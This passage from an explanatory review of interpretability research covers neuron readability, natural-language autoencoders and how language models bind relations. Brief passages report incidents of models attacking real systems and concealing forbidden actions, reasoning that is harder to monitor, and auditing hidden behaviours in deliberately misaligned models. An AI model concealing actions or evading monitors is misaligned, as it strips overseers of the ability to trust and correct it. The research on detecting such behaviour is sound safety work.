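Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce the evidence that turned the field away from neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah studied a group of connected neurons in the image model InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, and they concluded that the model was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination, which was also the only example of its kind Cammarata ever saw.

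InceptionV1's last layer was especially discouraging because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained the model again at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions stood for broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This conflicts with the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run out of room, since the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most. Elhage and colleagues had seen unrelated features share space in their toy networks, but those features were independent random numbers,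 so the networks had no broader concept to merge them into. This may explain the difference.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to neighbouring things as well during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call them unrelated, so any count of clean neurons depends on how long a chain the rater accepts. Still, following a neuron through training is better evidence than finding a connection afterwards, because researchers can check that the steps happened in that order.

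*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that the neurons of AlexNet, a 2012 image model, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components did. This suggests that readable neurons depend on the architecture. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's result, because AlexNet lacks the later architectural changes.

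### Neurons in current language models

A neuron in a current language model usually computes two weighted sums, passes one through a function similar to ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. When the product is negative, the neuron subtracts its fixed vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately because they can have different meanings.

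Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The new estimate depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Better tools also account for part of the change. An automatic tool wrongly classified this neuron as having unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

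Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the measurements behind Goodfire's case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so most activations matter little at any given moment. They then traced what makes each neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions include a neuron that usually represents Colorado but occasionally represents tornadoes.

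Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is the same easy comparison that lets broad labels for latents score well.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values in place of a neuron that the researchers had switched off repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.
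- A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than any passage in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the strictest of the three because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, and the score depends on the effect on the model. It covers only strong activations, but those have most of the influence on later layers.

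### How many neurons does a token need?

Even if every neuron has a short description, a researcher may need to read thousands of them to understand what the model does with one token. The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert in each layer of Goodfire's model, which processes every token and from which Tigges and colleagues removed no activations. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included, compared with 7.8% in the other experts alone. Ranking all the neurons together would lower the 18% to 12% for the same loss.

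The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer per token, compared with 20 to 200 active latents in a typical sparse autoencoder. The comparison is rough, because replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction may raise the loss by more than 2.9%. But it shows that even if neurons are readable, a dictionary can offer a much shorter list of active units.

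A circuit has to explain only one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, so it can use a shorter list of neurons and leave out those that matter only for other predictions. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may also come from the router. If the router sends an expert only legal text, the expert's neurons will seem to respond to narrow topics even if they would also respond to other kinds of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet repeated this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

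testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire's results rest on. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so the post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

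### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most earlier work named neurons by the text that makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at the vector that a neuron adds and translated it into words with the Jacobian lens. This method, from Anthropic, estimates how a small change at one layer affects what comes later, averaged over many tokens.

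One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An existing automatic description of when this neuron fires does not include the name. Shone and Dunlap found that, across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

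This test covers less than the original complaint about neurons, that they fire on unrelated inputs at different times. The result also depends on the lens. Anthropic reported in October that some tokens add a lot of noise to the average, and described an improved lens that mostly discards those tokens.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so people labelling neurons don't need to change an output vector's description from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

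In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for practical tasks by their descriptions and output words, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, the kind of discovery where dictionaries had seemed most useful. Future claims that dictionaries help with such discovery therefore need a comparison with neurons. Neurons are also becoming easier to search. In November, Neuronpedia announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

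### Does this leave anything for a dictionary to do?

If neurons are mostly readable, polysemantic neurons are no longer good evidence for superposition. But superposition could still occur in the residual stream, where a vector of a few thousand numbers has to hold information from every earlier layer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition there but not in the MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components than there are neurons.

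Most of the dictionaries discussed so far describe the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, though the neurons of earlier layers offer a way to describe part of it. Leaving aside details such as rescaling, the activation vector at any layer is

x = t + A + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here t is the token's starting vector, A is everything attention has added, and each w is the fixed vector of an earlier neuron with activation a. This looks like the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, but researchers can record every activation exactly and don't have to learn the directions.

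But the sum has far more terms than a dictionary's reconstruction, and A has no neurons in it. Attention brings in information from other tokens as a vector, and readable neurons elsewhere don't explain what that vector contains. A later neuron also receives only the total. If 50 earlier neurons each add a little of the "French" direction, the later neuron responds to their combined effect, so the natural unit is the direction they share. Sparse autoencoders look for such directions. The neuron studies are a good reason to try neurons first in an MLP layer, but they don't show that neurons can replace a dictionary for the residual stream.

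### Describing an activation in a sentence

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of an autoencoder but replaced the list of latents with text. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector from the residual stream into a written description. A second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. The researchers train both models together to make the rebuilt vector match the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

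The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing a word, like switching a latent on or off, has no slope, so the training program can't use the error to adjust the verbalizer in the ordinary way. Instead, the verbalizer tries out descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents readability as the main advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose output is still complex. Sentences can also express things that a list of latents leaves out. For example, "the dog is biting the man" shows who is biting whom, but a list containing "dog", "man" and "biting" does not. However, a list gives each latent a strength and a direction, so a researcher can remove one latent and calculate exactly how the vector changes. The words in a sentence have no strengths or directions assigned to them.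 Volume also remains a problem, because describing every token of a 500-token reply would produce 500 separate texts.

### How faithful is the sentence?

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. In principle, the two models could use words as a private code, with "harbour" standing for a direction unrelated to harbours. The verbalizer could also add plausible details that the reconstructor ignores, since they would not affect the score.

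Relations are a good example of this risk. To write a grammatical English sentence about a bite, the verbalizer has to say who bit whom, even if the activation vector doesn't contain that information. If the vectors for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are identical at the chosen token, either sentence gives an equally good reconstruction, so a fluent description doesn't prove that the model represents the relation. If the vectors differ, training favours the right sentence only when the reconstructor has learned to produce different vectors for the two sentences.

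This suggests a test. Write R(s) for the vector that the reconstructor produces from sentence s. A researcher can swap "dog" and "man" to get a new sentence s′, and edit the activation vector h as follows:

h′ = h + R(s′) − R(s)

This keeps the reconstruction error, as the earlier edits of latents did. If the model then answers as though the man had done the biting, the edit has changed something the model uses. If the two reconstructions are the same, the sentence's word order had no effect on its score.

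The published evidence is mostly about usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check findings from model audits. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data. An occasional false description does limited harm in such an investigation because the auditor can check it in other ways, but it is more serious in a monitor that has to raise an alarm by itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes this criticism and adds that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it.

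### Two laboratories change course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team planned to choose problems where it had an advantage over other researchers, and to measure progress on concrete test tasks. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when they fail, so a learned dictionary would come later.

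A commenter on the post objected to this approach, arguing that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, methods that study a model's internals require more resources than ones that use only its outputs, so judging them all by the same test scores favors whichever methods score well, whether or not they improve understanding. The team's strategy does allow curiosity-driven work, but that work has a time limit and must end with a test task.

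Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how those components interact. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions.

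For monitoring, the team has had more success with tools that turn activations into text, and some of Anthropic's production monitors now build on them. Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Dictionaries have more potential use in investigations, and Anthropic was still developing its turn-averaged dictionaries for that work in June.

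## How could a network represent relations between features?

A scene in which a duck sits on a capybara contains at least two features, and under the linear representation hypothesis a network stores them by adding their directions. The sum of the duck direction and the capybara direction is the same in either order, so a capybara sitting on a duck gets the same vector. Wattenberg and Viégas use this example to show that a plain sum doesn't record which animal is on top. An extra feature for "one animal is on another" doesn't help, because it would be active in both scenes.

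In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks have an intrinsic problem with directed relations, such as which of two animals is on top of the other. Anyone who can understand one arrangement can understand the reverse, which makes sense if thoughts consist of parts that people can rearrange. In their view, a network could have this ability only by implementing a system of symbols. Some researchers replied that the success of networks makes symbols unnecessary. Others described ways of combining vectors that preserve the relation, so that a later step can recover which animal is on top. Researchers can test each of these mechanisms by trying to read or edit a relation inside a trained model in the way it implies.

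### A matrix for each role

One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding. To represent the ordered pair (x, y), choose two fixed matrices A and B and compute

r = Ax + By

Suppose the duck direction is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the capybara direction is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A, for the animal on top, leave a vector unchanged, and let B, for the animal underneath, swap the first two numbers with the last two. The two scenes now get different vectors:

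duck on capybara: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

capybara on duck: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

We can check whether the duck is on top by taking the inner product with A times the duck direction, which is (1, 0, 0, 0). The result is 1 for the first scene and 0 for the second.

The roles don't need separate coordinates, as they have in this example. If A and B are random rotations of a space with many dimensions, the directions for "duck on top" and "duck underneath" will be nearly perpendicular, and the same inner products will recover each feature approximately. There is more interference because the space now holds twice as many directions, and the extra ones would be echo features.

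The method also extends to trees. If a node has two children with vectors c₁ and c₂, its vector can be M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, and its parent can combine that vector with another in the same way. The vector of the second child of a first child is then multiplied by M₁M₂, and that of the first child of a second child by M₂M₁. These products usually differ, so each place in the tree has its own transformation.

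Attention does something similar, since each head multiplies vectors from other tokens by a matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact, because a single head's matrix passes on only part of a vector, the network includes nonlinear steps, and different heads may not write in nearly perpendicular directions.

Fixed roles also fail when one vector holds two pairs. Suppose a duck sits on a capybara and a frog sits on a turtle. The vector is A(duck + frog) + B(capybara + turtle), the same as if the frog sat on the capybara and the duck sat on the turtle.

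### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, from the late 1980s, multiply each filler by its role. The product of a filler vector f and a role vector r is a table, written f rᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of f times the j-th number of r. The tables for all the pairs add up to one representation:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, illustrate this with the sequence 2, 1, 7, where the digits are fillers and their places are roles. For a version with numbers, let the digit 2 be (1, 0), the digit 1 be (0, 1) and the digit 7 be (1, 1). Let the first place be (1, 0, 0), the second (1, 1, 0) and the third (0, 0, 1). Adding the three tables gives

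T = [1 0 1; 1 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The sequence 2, 7, 1 gives [2 1 0; 1 1 1], so the order matters.

Recovering a filler is called unbinding. For each role, we need a vector u whose inner product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with the others. For the first place, u is (1, −1, 0). Its inner products with the two rows of T are 1 and 0, which give the filler (1, 0), the digit 2. Using the first role vector instead would give (1, 1), the digit 7, because the vectors for the first two places are not orthogonal. For the second place, u is (0, 1, 0), which gives (0, 1), the digit 1. For the third, u is (0, 0, 1), which gives (1, 1), the digit 7. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

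A network can also multiply two fillers directly. The product x yᵀ binds x to y, and multiplying it by y returns x times the squared length of y. This solves the problem with two pairs of animals. If the four animal directions are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the sum of the two products by the capybara direction returns the duck direction, and multiplying it by the turtle direction returns the frog direction.

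The disadvantage is the table's size, since two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a million entries. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods, most of which compress this table to the length of the original vectors. For example, circular convolution adds up the entries along each diagonal of the table, wrapping round at the edges. Either vector can then be approximately recovered from the result and the other vector.

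Other members of the family use vectors of zeros and ones. They rearrange the digits of y with a fixed permutation P and compare the result with x:

r = x ⊕ P(y)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match. Let x be 1010 and y be 0110, and let P move every digit one place to the right, so that P(y) is 0011. Then r = x ⊕ P(y) is 1001, and r ⊕ P(y) is 1010, which recovers x. Recovering x this way requires already knowing y, and storing much information this way requires very long vectors.

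### Do trained networks contain tensor products?

Wattenberg and Viégas described the early evidence as mixed. Results were largely negative in a study of CLIP, a model that links images and text, but more positive in some work on recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) has since reported much stronger evidence from language models.

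The researchers specify which fillers and roles an input contains, then learn a vector for each filler and role, along with a linear map that turns the table into a vector of the right size. They train these so that the resulting vector matches the network's own as closely as possible. They then replace the network's vectors with the fitted ones and check whether the output is still correct.

The vector at the full stop after a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" can contain who did what to whom. For seven language models, a separate decoder could reconstruct the whole sentence from this one vector without errors, and it did equally well with the fitted version of the vector. But the decoder was a new network, so this doesn't show that the language models themselves use the information.

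McCoy and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b and six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones, each with a role such as "adjective describing the object". They replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer, keeping only the original vectors for the fixed parts of the prompt. Accuracy on all six tasks stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

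They could also edit the structure. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the fitted vectors for "polite" describing the object and added those for "polite" describing the subject. When asked to change the sentence's tense, the model usually responded as if the economists had been polite. This kind of edit worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

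One objection is that the network might have a separate, unrelated direction for every combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject". To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the vectors. If the directions were unrelated, the fit could only guess where to put the remaining words, and with three unseen combinations it would guess correctly one time in six. It did much better than that on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all except arithmetic. The directions for one word in different roles must therefore be systematically related.

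However, the fit doesn't show which mechanism the network uses. Multiplying a filler by a role and then applying a fixed linear map has the same effect as multiplying the filler by a matrix that depends on the role, so with a fixed list of roles, this form includes additive matrix binding as a special case. McCoy and colleagues note that it also includes all the major vector symbolic architectures, and they don't claim that a transformer computes a tensor product.

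The researchers also had to choose the roles. For sentences with varied grammar, roles that count a word's position from both ends of the sentence matched the full-stop vectors better than roles based on syntax, so these vectors seem to store mainly word order. But in GPT-OSS, edits based on a sentence's grammar worked far better than edits based only on word order. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks implement symbolic structure approximately, a position between that of Fodor and Pylyshyn and that of the critics who saw no need for symbols.

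### Relations between token vectors

Matrix binding, tensor products and their compressed versions can store a complete relation in one vector. In the remaining mechanisms, the relation depends on vectors at two or more tokens, so it cannot be identified from any one of those vectors alone.

A difference between vectors can encode a relation, as in the earlier example of "king" and "queen". Wattenberg and Viégas describe a related finding about syntax from Hewitt and Manning's 2019 work on the language model BERT. A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning found a single matrix M for which

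‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ the tree distance between words i and j

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the words' token vectors in a middle layer. The square makes sense if every link is a step of length 1 in a direction perpendicular to the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, two such steps cover a distance of √2, whose square is 2.

Distances alone don't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". In both sentences, each noun is one link from "bit" and two from the other noun. The directions of the differences might separate subject from object, and later work suggested that they encode the type of dependency. This kind of probe also doesn't show that BERT uses the information, only that it is available.

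A more general approach is to apply a linear map to one vector to get another. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They took the vector s for "Miles Davis" from an intermediate layer and the vector o from which the model predicts "trumpet", and approximated the computation between them as

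o ≈ Ws + b

To find W, they measured how small changes in s change o and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. They also scaled up the effect of W, because the averages underestimated it. In GPT-J, the map agreed with the model's prediction for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. The king-and-queen method, which uses b alone, was much less accurate. For some relations, such as a company and its chief executive, the model often gave the right answer, but they found no good linear map.

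This variation may depend more on the subject's vector than on the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% agreement for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father. They then estimated what each subject's vector makes the model likely to output after a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for". Across 28 relations, the rank of the relation's correct answer in this estimate correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear map, although the estimate used no information about the relation. Linear maps thus seem to work best when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. The number of possible answers also matters. The map for the gender of a name is more accurate than this estimate predicts because there are only two possible answers.

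These maps retrieve facts that the model learned in training. When a relation first appears in the prompt, such as a particular dog biting a particular man, the weights don't contain it, so the model has to store the connection in its activations.

### Shared identifiers

Databases often link two records by giving them the same identifier. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models do something similar. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. Their hypothesis is that the model adds a matching pair of vectors to the tokens of each pair:

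Alice: f(Alice) + b(1), France: g(France) + c(1)

Bob: f(Bob) + b(2), Thailand: g(Thailand) + c(2)

Here f and g represent the content, while b and c represent the identifiers. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe the identifiers directly, so they estimated c(2) − c(1) by averaging the difference between the activations for countries mentioned second and those for countries mentioned first. In LLaMA-30B, adding this difference to the activations for "France" and subtracting it from those for "Thailand" made the model swap the two people's cities. Accuracy on the original question fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's identifiers had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

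Identifiers from one subject can also work in another. In a version with three pairs, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the task about capitals, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own identifiers and 31% for random vectors. Identifiers made by mixing existing ones also worked, as long as they were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

An identifier has no meaning by itself. The b(1) in Alice's vector gives no information about France until the model compares it with the identifier on another token. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, in which case they would not form the stable directions that dictionary learning looks for.

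The identifiers that a model uses to bind entities to attributes may not be entirely random. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and shows that changing activations in this subspace alters which attributes the model binds to which entities. Feng and Steinhardt had found that moving a token's apparent position barely affected the answers. The two findings are compatible if the model encodes "first" or "second" in the identifier when it processes the pair, and afterwards no longer depends on the tokens' positions.

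### Pointers

A pointer is a reference to the place where information is stored. In a transformer, one token's vector could hold the position of another:

r = tᵢ + Apⱼ

where pⱼ represents position j and A is a matrix for the relation. To read the pointer, an attention head uses it to find position j and copy the content from there.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found evidence that Llama-7B uses position to link an object to its box. Their prompts listed seven objects in seven labelled boxes and asked what one box contained. A set of 72 attention heads could do the task as well as the whole model. To find out what the heads pass on, the researchers copied their outputs from a prompt with different objects and box labels into the model's run on the original prompt. If the other prompt asked about the third box, copying the outputs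 of certain heads made the model name the third object in the original list. The objects and labels differed between the prompts, so these heads must pass on a position, which other heads then use to fetch the object.

A later experiment separates the pointer from the content it retrieves. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In one example, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In a second story with other drinks, tea comes first and is the correct answer. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which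 is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the vector must have contained something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model then looked up in the original story.

Order alone is not enough to represent relations in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed prompts for which different mechanisms would give different answers. The first prompt contains "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and a question about what Tim loves. In the second, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. They copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first. The answer should then be "jam" if the vector refers to the second person, "ale" if it refers to Ann, and "pie" if it points directly to "pie".

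The model, Gemma 2 2B, used all three mechanisms. With 20 people in the list, it relied mostly on order for the first and last people. For those in the middle, order explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others were near misses. A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for order alone. The direct pointer may exist because attention can't use later words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model needs another way to find the name when asked who loves tea.

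Models can also combine storage in one vector with storage across tokens. When McCoy and colleagues changed which word GPT-OSS represented in a given role, editing only that word's token worked almost as well as also editing every later token. When they moved a word to a new role, editing one token worked much less well, so the model must spread information about structure over many vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt found the opposite arrangement in a multiple-choice task, where a model had to learn from the prompt which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". When they copied in only the vectors at the end of each option from a prompt with the letters swapped, the model's answers almost completely reversed. Those vectors contained both the letter and the option, so the model could link the two without a shared identifier.

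## What does a sparse autoencoder return when the data are relational?

A vector that represents a duck on a capybara is a list of numbers, so researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on many vectors like it. The contents of the resulting dictionary depend on how the network combined its representations of the two animals. Wattenberg and Viégas worked through the mechanisms under idealised conditions and conjectured that two kinds of error would occur. A dictionary may contain several latents for one concept, or it may have no latent for something the network represents. They called for others to test both conjectures.

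### One concept, several directions

Suppose a network has m concepts, with nearly perpendicular directions v₁ to vₘ. Each vector x contains each concept with probability 1/m, so it contains one on average. A good dictionary-learning method should recover the m directions from a large sample of such vectors. Now suppose the network binds two of these vectors with a random matrix A:

z = x + Ay

If x contains "duck" and y contains "capybara", z is the duck direction plus A times the capybara direction. Every z is a sum of a few directions from a list of 2m:

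v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ

Because A is random, the second half of the list is nearly perpendicular to the first. The directions also occur equally often, so a method that found m directions in x should find 2m in z. The duck gets one latent for each role, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give three directions per concept, and a binary tree with three levels of branching could give eight, one for each leaf.

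Real attention heads may produce fewer echoes than this, because a head passes on only part of each vector, and a concept that it doesn't pass on has no echo. If Av points in almost the same direction as v, the dictionary will probably learn one latent for both, and that latent won't show which role the concept has.

The two duck latents are accurate, since the network uses two directions. But the list of latents becomes much longer, and people can't easily see how it is organised unless they know the matrix A.

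### When concepts multiply

Binding by multiplication can create far more directions than matrix binding. If the network stores a compressed version of the table x yᵀ, that version has one term for each pairing of a concept in x with a concept in y. Three concepts in each give nine active directions instead of six. Across the whole dataset, there are up to m² directions instead of 2m.

With m = 1,000, that is a million directions. If each concept is present in one vector in 1,000, a given ordered pair occurs once in a million samples, while an echo feature still occurs once in 1,000. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to get a latent, while "inspiring architecture" is not. They call representations that are out of reach for this reason "dark matter".

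This problem grows with the number of concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept seen once in n tokens needed a dictionary with about n live latents. By that rule, a dictionary with a million live latents could include many of the pairs in this example. But if there were 100,000 concepts, each present once in 100,000 tokens and independent of the others, a pair would occur once in 10 billion tokens, and the dictionary would need about 10 billion live latents. Real concepts don't combine independently, so some pairs would be much more common.

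Multiplication also makes it hard for a dictionary to represent the general concept. Suppose prepositions occur equally often in 1,000 contexts, and the directions for "preposition in this context" are all perpendicular. The average of these directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with each of them, so a latent along the average would reconstruct none of them well. A linear probe could still detect prepositions by adding up the readings for all 1,000 directions, although compression would add interference. Information about prepositions could therefore be easy to read from the network even if the dictionary had no latent for prepositions in general.

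### Information without a latent

Some binding methods leave no direction for a dictionary to find. In the binary scheme r = x ⊕ P(y), suppose every digit of y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Then each digit of r is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever x is. So r alone contains no information about x, and no latent computed from r can represent x.

The evidence suggests that the identifiers that link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand have some regularity from one text to the next. Wattenberg and Viégas feared that they were random, in which case a dictionary would also miss them. Feng and Steinhardt computed the average difference between first and second identifiers, and adding it to the activations swapped the model's answers. If the identifiers were random, that average would be close to zero and adding it would not have swapped the answers. In *Representational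 Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, a single principal component encodes the order on which binding depends. If a method as simple as principal component analysis can find this direction, a dictionary should be able to find it too.

A latent for such an identifier would probably fire on a large share of tokens, since every text with several entities needs identifiers. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire this often, called dense latents, and found that many come in pairs with opposite directions. When they removed the space these latents cover from the activations and trained new dictionaries, few new dense latents appeared, so dense latents seem to come from the activations rather than from a fault in training. Some appeared to track position, and others to be involved in binding to a context. Gemma Scope 2's penalty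 on dense latents may therefore make its dictionaries worse at showing this kind of information.

Even a perfect identifier latent gives only half of the relation, because someone has to compare the lists for "Alice" and "France" to learn that they belong together. Let s be 1 if a person has the first identifier and −1 if they have the second, and define t the same way for a country. The two belong together when s × t = 1. No weighted sum of s and t can separate the two matching cases from the two mismatched ones, so a single latent that took both numbers as input could not detect all the matches and only the matches.

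*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures binding using probes with different structures. It reports a quadratic structure, based on products of this kind, in a vector that summarises a whole input. The paper cautions that the probes measure what can be decoded, which may include information the model cannot use.

Zhang and McCoy found information that a network used but a linear probe could not fully read. They trained small recurrent networks to read six symbols and write them in reverse. One type, the GRU, did this perfectly, but a linear probe on its final vector identified the first symbol only 58.7% of the time. When a tensor product fit replaced this vector, the network still wrote the whole sequence correctly in 99.96% of cases. A sparse autoencoder's encoder also starts from a single weighted sum for each latent, so it would probably have the same difficulty as the probe.

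### Predicting and controlling

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy and illustrate it with toxic text. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let the direction for toxicity, v, be (1, 0), and let Av be (0, 1). The first number in an activation then shows whether the current word is toxic, and the second shows whether the previous word was.

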